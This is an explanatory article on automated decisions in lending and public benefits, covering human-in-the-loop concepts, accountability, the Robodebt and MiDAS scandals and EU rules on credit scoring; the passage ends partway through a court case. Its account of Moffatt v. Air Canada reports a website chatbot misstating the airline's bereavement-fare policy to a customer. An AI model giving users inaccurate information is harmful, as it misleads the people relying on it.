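# Over-automated AI decisions, human responsibility, and why regulators favour a human in the loop

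## When does an AI product make a decision, and who answers for it?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends to someone, how much an insurer charges, or whether a benefits office pays. Some systems follow a few fixed rules, while others use machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. In its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that automation makes decisions faster and more consistent, and lets a small firm handle many more customers. It also warns that one error, such as out-of-date data, can affect large numbers of people, and that a firm may struggle to explain its own decisions.

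Automated decisions are already routine in parts of consumer lending. Upstart, a US company that supplies lending software to banks, reported in May 2026 that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". The figure covers only completed loans, so it does not show how applications are refused, and staff at a partner bank may still have looked at some of the files.

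Lawmakers often respond by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Whether that helps depends on what the person does there, and writers describing this use "decision", "in the loop" and "accountable" to mean different things.

### One loan application

Ruth Pickering, a fictional self-employed plasterer, applies to a bank for £8,000 to buy a van. Her application goes through six stages, and the bank can choose whether to involve a person at each one.

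| Stage | What happens | With a person | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | The bank collects her income, debts and credit history | A clerk types in figures from her tax returns | She fills in a web form and software fetches her credit file |
| Score | The bank estimates a 9% chance that she will default | An underwriter judges the risk from the file | A model computes the figure |
| Recommendation | 9% is above the bank's limit of 6%, which points to "decline" | An underwriter proposes an outcome and adds a note | Software compares the score with the limit |
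| Decision | The refusal takes effect | A loan officer reads the file and refuses | The system refuses |
| Notice of reasons | The bank tells her why | The officer writes to her | Software picks reasons from a list |
| Appeal | She contests the refusal | An employee reopens the file | A web form runs the same model again |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and Ruth's case shows why. The 9% is a prediction. It has no effect on her by itself, and it could lead to a smaller loan, a higher rate or a phone call instead of a refusal. She loses the van when the refusal takes effect.

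A person who is involved only at some other stage does not make that refusal a human decision. Under the ICO's guidance on the main British data protection law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), someone who only types in the data does not count. Neither does someone who designed the system, because the design work came long before any decision about Ruth. The appeal does not make the original decision a human one either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's algorithm sets credit limits and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

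An automated decision is a decision about a person that takes effect without anyone judging that person's case. Decision support is software output, such as a score or recommendation, that a person uses to make the decision. The ICO's example of decision support is a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late, after which the HR manager looks at the data and decides whether to issue a warning. Its example of an automated decision is an insurer that sorts drivers into "safe" and "unsafe" from their social media posts, turns the label into a risk score and sets the premium from the score with no person involved. Data protection law calls the scoring "profiling", and the automated decision is setting the premium.

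Some automatic refusals fall outside all this. In the ICO's view, a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and the card terminal only applies it. The same is probably true of a bank with a flat rule against lending to anyone under 18. Ruth's refusal is different because it was based on an evaluation of her.

### A gate or a switch

Engineers and lawyers use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely to describe a person's role in such a system. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "in the loop" can mean an annotator who labels training examples or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting the cases by cause and effect instead.

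On their account, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override one. A rough test for Ruth's bank is to imagine that the whole lending department is off sick. If no refusals are sent until staff return, the design has a human in the loop. If the letters go out anyway, it has at most a human on the loop.

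Approval and veto are only one level apart on a scale of automation that researchers have used since 2000. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that this single step changes the kind of role the human has. The example of an inattentive loan officer supports their argument, since Ruth would be left waiting under an approval rule but refused under a veto rule.

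People on the loop also act at different times. A supervisor who watches the queue of refusals and can pull one before it goes out works synchronously, in Baum and Laux's terms. An analyst who reviews last week's refusals works asynchronously and can get the limit changed for later applicants, but Ruth's refusal has already gone out. In a third mode, which they call anticipatory, the head of credit risk sets boundaries before the applications arrive and revises them as results come in. One boundary might be that the system may not refuse anyone with under two years of accounts. Only the supervisor can intervene in Ruth's own case, while the analyst and the head of credit risk shape the process it passes through.

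Whether a human is in the loop depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. Suppose a credit bureau computes a score and sells it to a bank, where a loan officer must approve each refusal. The bank's lending process then includes a human check, but the bureau's scoring process may involve no person. Where the boundary is drawn has legal consequences. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

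The definition of a gate does not require the gatekeeper to think, so Baum and Laux ask separately whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the machine. An officer who reads Ruth's accounts and weighs the 9% against them could have, but one who has seen only the 9% could not, and is a poor check on the number. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for someone on the loop who has the preparation and the position to notice trouble and intervene. They conclude that such a person may protect people better than one who has to click "approve" on every file. This conclusion follows from their definitions, and it would take experiments to show how reviewers behave in practice.

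### Four ways to be responsible

Suppose the 9% was wrong because the credit bureau had mixed up Ruth's file with that of another Ruth Pickering, who had defaulted on a car loan. Asking who is responsible for the refusal could mean who must account for it, who must pay, who deserves blame or who caused it.

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The usual source for this definition is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also fits a bank fairly well. An organisation can be the actor, so the bank qualifies even if no single employee made the decision. The forum might be a court, a regulator or an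 ombudsman.

If any of these parts is missing, what remains is weaker than accountability. A bank that publishes its scoring formula is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable for that alone, because no particular forum has scrutinised it. A bank that replies to Ruth only out of courtesy also falls short, because it had no obligation to reply. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for products built on language models, adopts Bovens's relation and also distinguishes accountability from transparency and explainability.

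Scholars disagree most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, but requires only that consequences be possible, and he includes bad publicity and blocked decisions as well as fines. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a failure to a parliament that can punish it. Kun (2025) takes the same position on AI in *Can AI be Accountable?*, citing Magna Carta, which in 1215 let barons question the king and back their questions with armed force. "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," Kun writes. Kun also describes Lindberg's narrower view that accountability includes only the sanction for failing to answer properly.

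By this standard, a refused applicant has only partial rights. According to the Blog of the APA (2023), a philosophers' site, an applicant turned down for a loan by a human adviser can ask for the adviser's reasons. With software, somebody has to arrange for there to be a person to ask. In the EU, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive is meant to ensure this. Where a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation, put their own point of view and request a review. These rights cover explaining and questioning, but a request for review is not a sanction, so the consequences have to come from a regulator or a court.

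Causing the outcome is a much looser connection. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) defines a cause as any necessary element in a set of conditions that was enough to bring the result about. The bureau's mix-up, the bank's 6% limit and the model all meet that definition, which doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong.

Liability is the legal duty to pay, or to bear a penalty, for harm. It falls on people and institutions, not software, because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person. Liability often requires more than causing harm. In common-law countries, for example, a negligence claim needs a duty of care and a breach that led to the harm. But under vicarious liability an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit, and some rules impose strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. A court might therefore hold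 a bank liable for refusing someone like Ruth, and order it to compensate her, even though nobody at the bank can explain how the model arrived at 9%. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that attention to who must compensate whom tends to crowd out the question of who can answer for the harm.

Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, has stricter conditions. Porter and colleagues require that the person caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences and fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care. An engineer who built the model three years ago probably could not have foreseen the mix-up. A bureau employee who merged two files without comparing dates of birth may well meet every condition. Someone can owe an answer without deserving blame. According to *Anticipatory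 Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible person first owes an answer, and is exposed to blame only if that answer fails. If the 9% had been correct and the limit reasonable, the bank could have explained itself to a regulator and the matter would have ended there.

Other writers define the terms differently. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as a sub-type of accountability. Bovens's sense of accountability has a practical advantage for automated decisions because it focuses on having somebody who can explain what the firm did, which a firm can lose while still being able to pay damages.

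### When automation goes too far

Over-automation means automating a decision so far that nobody can explain it, correct it or be held to account for it. It comes in degrees. If a bank reverses a model's refusal as a favour, but nobody there can explain why the model refused, the decision is partly over-automated. The definition leaves out the speed of the decision and the number of people involved, and two awkward cases suggest that it should.

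In the first, a man applies for £500 on his phone at midnight and the money arrives a minute later, without anyone having read the application. This is plainly an automated decision. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, an older piece of British guidance, gives "an online decision to award a loan" as its first example. Approvals get little attention because happy customers rarely ask for reasons. But suppose he cannot repay, and a debt adviser asks why the bank lent to him. If the bank can retrieve the data and the limit it used, name the manager who approved that limit, and put the loan right if it was a mistake, then it automated the decision without over-automating it. If it kept no record, then even though nobody had reason to notice, the approval was over-automated from the start.

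In the second case, Ruth's refusal needs a clerk's signature, and the clerk signs without opening the file. Baum and Laux would count the clerk as in the loop, since they treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". But the refusal is also an automated decision, because nobody judged Ruth's case. UK law likewise treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated. A diagram of the bank's process would show a person at the decisive step, even though the clerk only signed the refusal.

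The clerk cannot explain the refusal, so whether the bank over-automated it depends on whether someone else there can explain and correct it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes the same weakness in government offices, where officials may accept a system's output without understanding it. It argues that if citizens can demand an answer from the official but not from the software's developer, answerability exists only in form. Ruth's bank may have a credit analyst who can trace the 9% to the bureau's file, spot the other Ruth Pickering and reverse the refusal. In that case the clerk was rubber-stamping, or approving the system's output without examining the case, but the bank can still answer for the refusal. If the bank has only the clerk's signature to show, it has over-automated the decision even though a human was in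 the loop.

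## How does responsibility disappear when a decision is fully automated?

Ruth Pickering's bank is invented, but government agencies have sent out hundreds of thousands of real decisions that nobody could properly explain or correct. Two of the best-documented cases, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, concerned public benefits. They are still useful for understanding lenders and insurers, because inquiries and courts made officials disclose emails, legal advice and error counts that a private firm would usually keep confidential.

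### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, took a person's earnings for the year from the tax office, spread them evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

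Averaging works only for someone with a steady wage. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports earning nothing for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, including the thirteen fortnights when she had no work. The system would count A$13,000 as undeclared income and send her a request to repay some of her benefit.

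DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years, but a mismatch used to start an investigation. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described the old process in an overview quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle it, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed this step. DHS sent a letter telling the person to explain the mismatch online, and if no good explanation came back, the system averaged the person's income and raised a debt, which could carry a 10% penalty.

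In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It was now questioning as many people in a week as its officers had investigated in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

No one seems to have measured how many of the debts were wrong. The closest estimate comes from a 2015 pilot, from which the Royal Commission concluded that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were "probably inaccurate" (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Counts of the people affected vary. The government refunded about 381,000 people, while the minister responsible in 2023 spoke of 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). Information Age reported in *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* that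 526,000 people received debt notices.

The government took about five years after the first internal warning to correct the error. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. By January 2017 the press was reporting many false debts. Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, and that April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS fixed those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The government stopped only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

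It then refunded A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some of the people the scheme pursued died by suicide.

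The consequences for officials were much smaller. Disciplinary inquiries found that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce*. Two were former heads of DHS, who faced no sanction because they had left the public service, The Nightly reported in *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*. Four who were still public servants received penalties such as fines and demotions, according to SBS News. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four others, including former prime minister Scott Morrison.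 It referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

The lack of a human in the loop only partly explains Robodebt's failure, though one lawyer took it to be the Royal Commission's main message, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version of the scheme, in which employees handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone did not reply. A person who has to apply a bad rule will produce the same bad debts as an automated system, but employees could not have sent 20,000 letters a week.

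### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a new computer system meant to find fraud. Bridge Michigan, a news site, described it as "designed to operate without human oversight". When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no satisfactory answer arrived within ten days, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

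Robodebt's notices in Australia alleged overpayment, whereas MiDAS made findings of fraud, which are also claims about a person's intentions. MiDAS inferred those intentions from a mismatch or a lack of reply.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. In December 2016 it published a review of about 22,000 of those findings, 93% of which were wrong. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called the system "completely reckless" and asked the state to re-examine every case from the period (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency went on to review the rest, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

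The rate fell partly because the later batches included cases that an employee had handled. When the review ended in August 2017, the agency reported that it had reversed about 85% of the fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of those with some human involvement. The two groups probably contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the employees helped. But involving employees did not solve the problem, since 44% of the fraud accusations in those cases were still wrong.

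In January 2017, Michigan released at least its fifth audit since 2011 criticising the agency (Associated Press, 2017). Among other things, the auditors criticised the agency for not being aggressive enough in pursuing employers who owed it money, and for filing claims on property in counties where the employers owned none. Auditors can examine an agency repeatedly without being asked whether a particular claimant committed fraud.

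Claimants had to go to court for that. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court considered their allegation that they were never told why MiDAS had flagged them. The court refused to give agency officials immunity because the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was already well established. The claimants had also sued three contractors that had worked on the system. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that people could not sue it for damages for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022, and the state settled that autumn for $20 million, seven years after the last fully automated finding. By Bridge Michigan's count, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, so the settlement comes to about $500 each, although not all of them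 were part of the lawsuit and many had already received refunds. The state had moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017.

### Where the explanation gets lost

Part of the trouble is what political theorists call the problem of many hands, a phrase Dennis Thompson applied to public officials in 1980. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes it as a situation where something bad happens at an organisation, but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. At Ruth's bank, the credit bureau supplied the file, a vendor trained the model, the bank's engineers connected the two, and the head of credit risk set the 6% limit, so each can truthfully say they did not refuse Ruth.

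The Australian agencies divided the work in the same way. The tax office supplied the earnings data, and one of its officials told the Royal Commission that it had not taken specific steps to check that every use of the data was lawful. The Department of Social Services knew the law, DHS ran the system, and ministers approved a proposal that did not mention the averaging. In Michigan, contractors did some of the work. When auditors criticised its systems again years later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed an aging system and "vendor dependence" for its difficulty in making changes quickly.

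People can also use the involvement of many others as an excuse. The Australian anti-corruption investigators identified two people who had made specific, dishonest choices, so responsibility for those choices had never disappeared. But identifying them took thousands of documents, more than 40 witnesses and the power to compel evidence, none of which is available to someone disputing a debt of a few hundred dollars.

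A second problem arises when the person affected calls to object. The employee who answers can see the result but can't change it, and the people who could change it don't take calls. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, calls this an "accountability sink", an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or system in a way that keeps objections from reaching anyone who could act on them. Accountability sinks can exist without computers. In one of Davies's examples, from 1999, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a government rule, and the officials who wrote it were not there.

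DHS deliberately created an accountability sink by leaving the compliance team's phone number off its letters, so that people would have to respond online, and telling compliance officers to send callers back to the website. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. They had the file, and probably the experience to see that a debt was wrong, but lacked the authority to do anything about it. Organisations sometimes go further and blame a reviewer who never had the power to change the result.

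Even a sympathetic official with authority needs to know why the system decided as it did. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, but the notices did not include it, and the Commission found that people could hardly work out from DHS's documents what had happened to them. Someone who cannot see that the agency divided a year's pay by 26 does not know to answer, "I was out of work until March." With a machine-learning model, the organisation itself may not know the reasons. If Ruth's bank did not store the data and the version of the model that produced the 9%, its analysts may be unable to reproduce the figure a year later, let alone defend it.

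Lacking reasons for their decisions, both agencies made the people affected prove their case. Australians had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although DHS's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) concludes that for many people the debts were effectively impossible to contest. Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact at all, so DHS could have predicted that most people would not reply. Some had moved house and never saw a letter. An unanswered letter had previously meant more work for a compliance officer, but under Robodebt it produced a debt, and in Michigan an unanswered questionnaire could produce a finding of fraud.

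The switch also removed the people who used to notice mistakes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) that before automation an employee intervened in every investigation. A phone call to a claimant settled one case, but it also taught the officer about common errors. For instance, employers often told the tax office that a three-month job had lasted a whole year. An officer who had made a few hundred such calls would have known that averaging could not work. Once the calls stop, the organisation learns about its errors from complaints, which it can ignore. DHS staff did raise concerns during 2016, but the briefings to the minister left out these concerns and reported record numbers of reviews.

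A lender may not even get complaints when its model wrongly refuses a loan. It finds out that it approved a bad borrower when the payments stop, but a rejected applicant who would have repaid goes to another lender or gives up on borrowing, and the first lender gets no record of the mistake. An underwriter who spoke to the applicant might have caught it. Without an underwriter, the lender can't tell the model's wrong refusals from its correct ones.

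### Why products drift towards full automation

Organisations usually end up making decisions they cannot explain by removing one expensive step at a time. Suppose a loan officer at Ruth's bank costs £30 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each application. Each file then costs £10 in staff time. With 200,000 applications a year, that is £2 million and around 40 full-time officers, compared with a few pence a file for the software. The saving appears in this year's budget, but no budget shows the good customers whom the software rejects but an officer would have approved.

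DHS planned about 867,000 reviews over three years but had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. At that rate, the reviews would have taken nearly 29 years. The anti-corruption investigators found that one of the two officials had known that investigating each case by hand would make the scheme "physically and economically untenable". The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. Keeping manual investigations would have meant giving up most of that money, which left little room to ask whether they were necessary.

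Targets then made it harder to reverse course. The Royal Commission found that managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. An incorrect debt counted towards both until somebody overturned it. Michigan had a similar problem because fraud penalties went into a state unemployment fund, and Levin also asked for a full audit of that fund. Insurers have the same kind of incentive, since they keep the money whenever they wrongly deny a claim. The incentive is weaker for banks, which do not usually earn money from a wrongful refusal.

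Speed is a better reason for automating. Someone who applies for £500 at midnight wants an answer before morning, and a lender that takes three days will lose customers to one that takes a minute. But speed matters mainly for approvals. Few people would mind waiting until the next day for a refusal if somebody had looked at their file.

Companies that sell decision software also have a reason to push for full automation. Their main selling point to banks is the share of cases that no employee needs to handle, which is why Upstart reports that share to investors. A product manager who sends more refusals to a person lowers that share. Decisions may improve as a result, but the improvement is difficult to show in a presentation.

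Automation can also fail to deliver the promised savings. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The people who approved a design have often left their roles by the time its wrong decisions become expensive. The government announced the Robodebt refunds only in 2020, and a different government had to deal with the settlement approved in 2026.

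### The responsibility gap

So far the missing responsibility has been an organisational failure, which a better-run organisation might have avoided. In a 2004 article called *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines no amount of good organisation would help. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour well enough and have control over it.
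2. With an ordinary machine somebody meets this condition. It is the manufacturer if the machine is defective, and the operator if they misuse it.
3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour in response to experience. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. The machine cannot be responsible for itself.
5. So there are things the machine does for which nobody is responsible.

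Society then has to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap. Krook applies the argument to AI agents. Krook's legal version of the fourth premise is that software has no legal personhood and cannot form an intention. Krook also thinks agents bring back the problem of many hands, since an agent's behaviour may depend on its developer's instructions, the user's request, and the other agents and tools it encounters.

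The argument does not explain Robodebt. Its third premise is false there, because the system followed fixed rules that people had written. Murray and colleagues call the algorithm comparatively simple and say its harms were entirely predictable from the start. MiDAS also followed a rule that somebody chose when it treated silence as fraud. Banning machine learning in 2013 would not have prevented either scandal.

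Matthias's argument fits some modern lending models better, though not perfectly. Many lenders train a model once and leave it unchanged until the next version, so it does not learn during use in the way Matthias had in mind. But the bank may still be unable to predict what the model will do with an unusual applicant, such as a plasterer who took a year off to look after a parent.

The first premise is more doubtful. The head of credit risk cannot foresee that the model will wrongly refuse Ruth, but can easily foresee that it will wrongly refuse some people. That person also controls whether the bank uses the model, for which customers, and what happens when a customer objects. If the bank gives customers no way to object, the head of credit risk is responsible for that choice, even if nobody understands how the model works. Similarly, a factory owner is responsible for leaving a machine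 without a guard, even if they cannot predict which worker it will injure.

Matthias's argument still holds in a narrower set of cases. Suppose the bank tested the model carefully, monitored it and ran a good appeals process, but the model still rejected an applicant it should have accepted. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that. One could call this a responsibility gap or just bad luck, and human underwriters also make honest mistakes. Even if nobody is to blame, the bank can still owe the applicant an explanation and a correction.

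### The firm stays liable

Lawyers' simpler reply to Matthias is that the organisation using the software has to pay for what the software does. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body in British Columbia, Canada.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount. The airline refused, though an employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

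Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada could not explain why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

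Small-claims rulings like this do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary negligence law, and a firm that blamed its loan software would probably do no better. So in one sense full automation leaves no gap in responsibility, because there is always an organisation to sue.

Moffatt, however, had an unusually easy case to prove. The chatbot's answer was in writing and the airline's own page showed that it was wrong, so the tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake. Ruth has only a letter of refusal. She has nowhere to look up her true probability of default, so she cannot tell whether she has a claim until somebody explains where the 9% came from.

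An organisation can also avoid explaining a decision by settling with the person who challenges it. In 2019 a Robodebt recipient took Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) to the Federal Court, and government lawyers advised that income averaging could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, instead of letting the court rule on whether averaging was lawful. This resolved one person's debt, but the scheme continued for everyone else until a second challenge forced DHS to address whether the method was lawful. A lender could keep a faulty model running in the same way by quietly settling with each customer who complains.

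Liability does not reliably deter the people who design these systems either. Most wrong decisions cost the person affected too little to be worth a lawsuit, and those who do sue can wait years. Michigan spent years disputing that it could owe any damages. In both countries, the money eventually came from public funds, not from the officials who had approved the systems.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended protections that compensation cannot provide. People affected by an automated government decision should have a clear route to a review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and agencies should open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Commission also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. An opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed. According to the article, people who challenge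 decisions under newer Australian assessment programmes can get a human reviewer, but the reviewer can only order a fresh assessment, and the system then makes the decision again.

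## May a lender refuse credit without a human decision?

A lender may refuse credit without a human decision in both the European Union and the United States, but the conditions differ. EU data protection law bans fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, but allows exceptions wide enough for many lenders to use. US federal law applies the same rules whether a person or a computer refuses the loan. The lender must give the applicant specific reasons and must not discriminate.

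### The European ban and its exceptions

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If Ruth Pickering had applied to a bank in Dublin, Article 22 would have covered her refusal. Britain inherited the article but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

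In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the text describes a right. A lender that automates refusals without qualifying for an exception therefore breaks the law from the first refusal, even if no customer complains.

There are three exceptions. A lender may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The lender needs a further justification to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

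Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely, and an applicant who needs a van for work may not feel free to say no. Lenders therefore have good reason to prefer the contract exception, but it applies only if automating the decision is "necessary". On a strict reading, Ruth's bank does not need to automate, because it could employ a loan officer to read her file. On a looser reading, automation is necessary once a bank has more applications than its staff could reasonably handle. European data protection authorities accepted in guidelines revised in 2018 that high volume can sometimes make routine human involvement impractical.

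A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but all of this can happen after the refusal. Article 22 therefore guarantees access to a human reviewer, which is much less than a human in the loop. In Ruth's case, a person would come in only at the appeal, the last of the six stages, and only if she asked. A European bank that qualifies for an exception could legally send out refusals without involving any staff, as long as someone dealt with the complaints later.

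### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau, so it can be unclear which company made the automated decision. SCHUFA, a private German bureau, predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

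OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018 and lost. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court examined the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court thought the word was broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The Court concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to lend.

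The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain the logic behind it, but it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The bureau does know, but it would have no duty to tell the customer. The Court dealt with this example of the problem of many hands by placing the duty on the bureau.

The judgment did not define "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses only 60 because its officers often find good reasons to lend. The judgment clearly covers scores sold to the first bank, but it gives the second bank and its credit bureau very little guidance.

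Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even where bank employees took part, if they followed the score nearly every time. This goes a little beyond the text, because the Court made no finding about what the bank's employees did, but it is a reasonable inference, since the test depends on how much the score determined the outcome. If this is right, a bank cannot take a credit bureau's score outside Article 22 by adding an officer who routinely agrees with it.

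The ruling applies less clearly when a lender calculates its own score. Ruth's bank produced the 9% itself, so it has both the information and the duty to explain, which leaves no gap for the ruling to close. The main issue would be whether an officer had really decided her case.

The Court held that credit bureaus may not do this kind of scoring unless an exception applies. The contract exception does not fit SCHUFA well, because OQ wanted a contract with the lender. A German provision on credit scoring might authorise it, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the provision because it regulates how firms use scores, not how they produce them.

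### What the lender has to explain

A right to contest a refusal is of little use to people who don't know why they were refused. The Court considered this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

CK asked the bureau how it had reached this result. It replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that rated her a very good risk. The operator had refused her because of the opposite assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had not told her enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the bureau had complied, although it had given her nothing new. CK went to court again.

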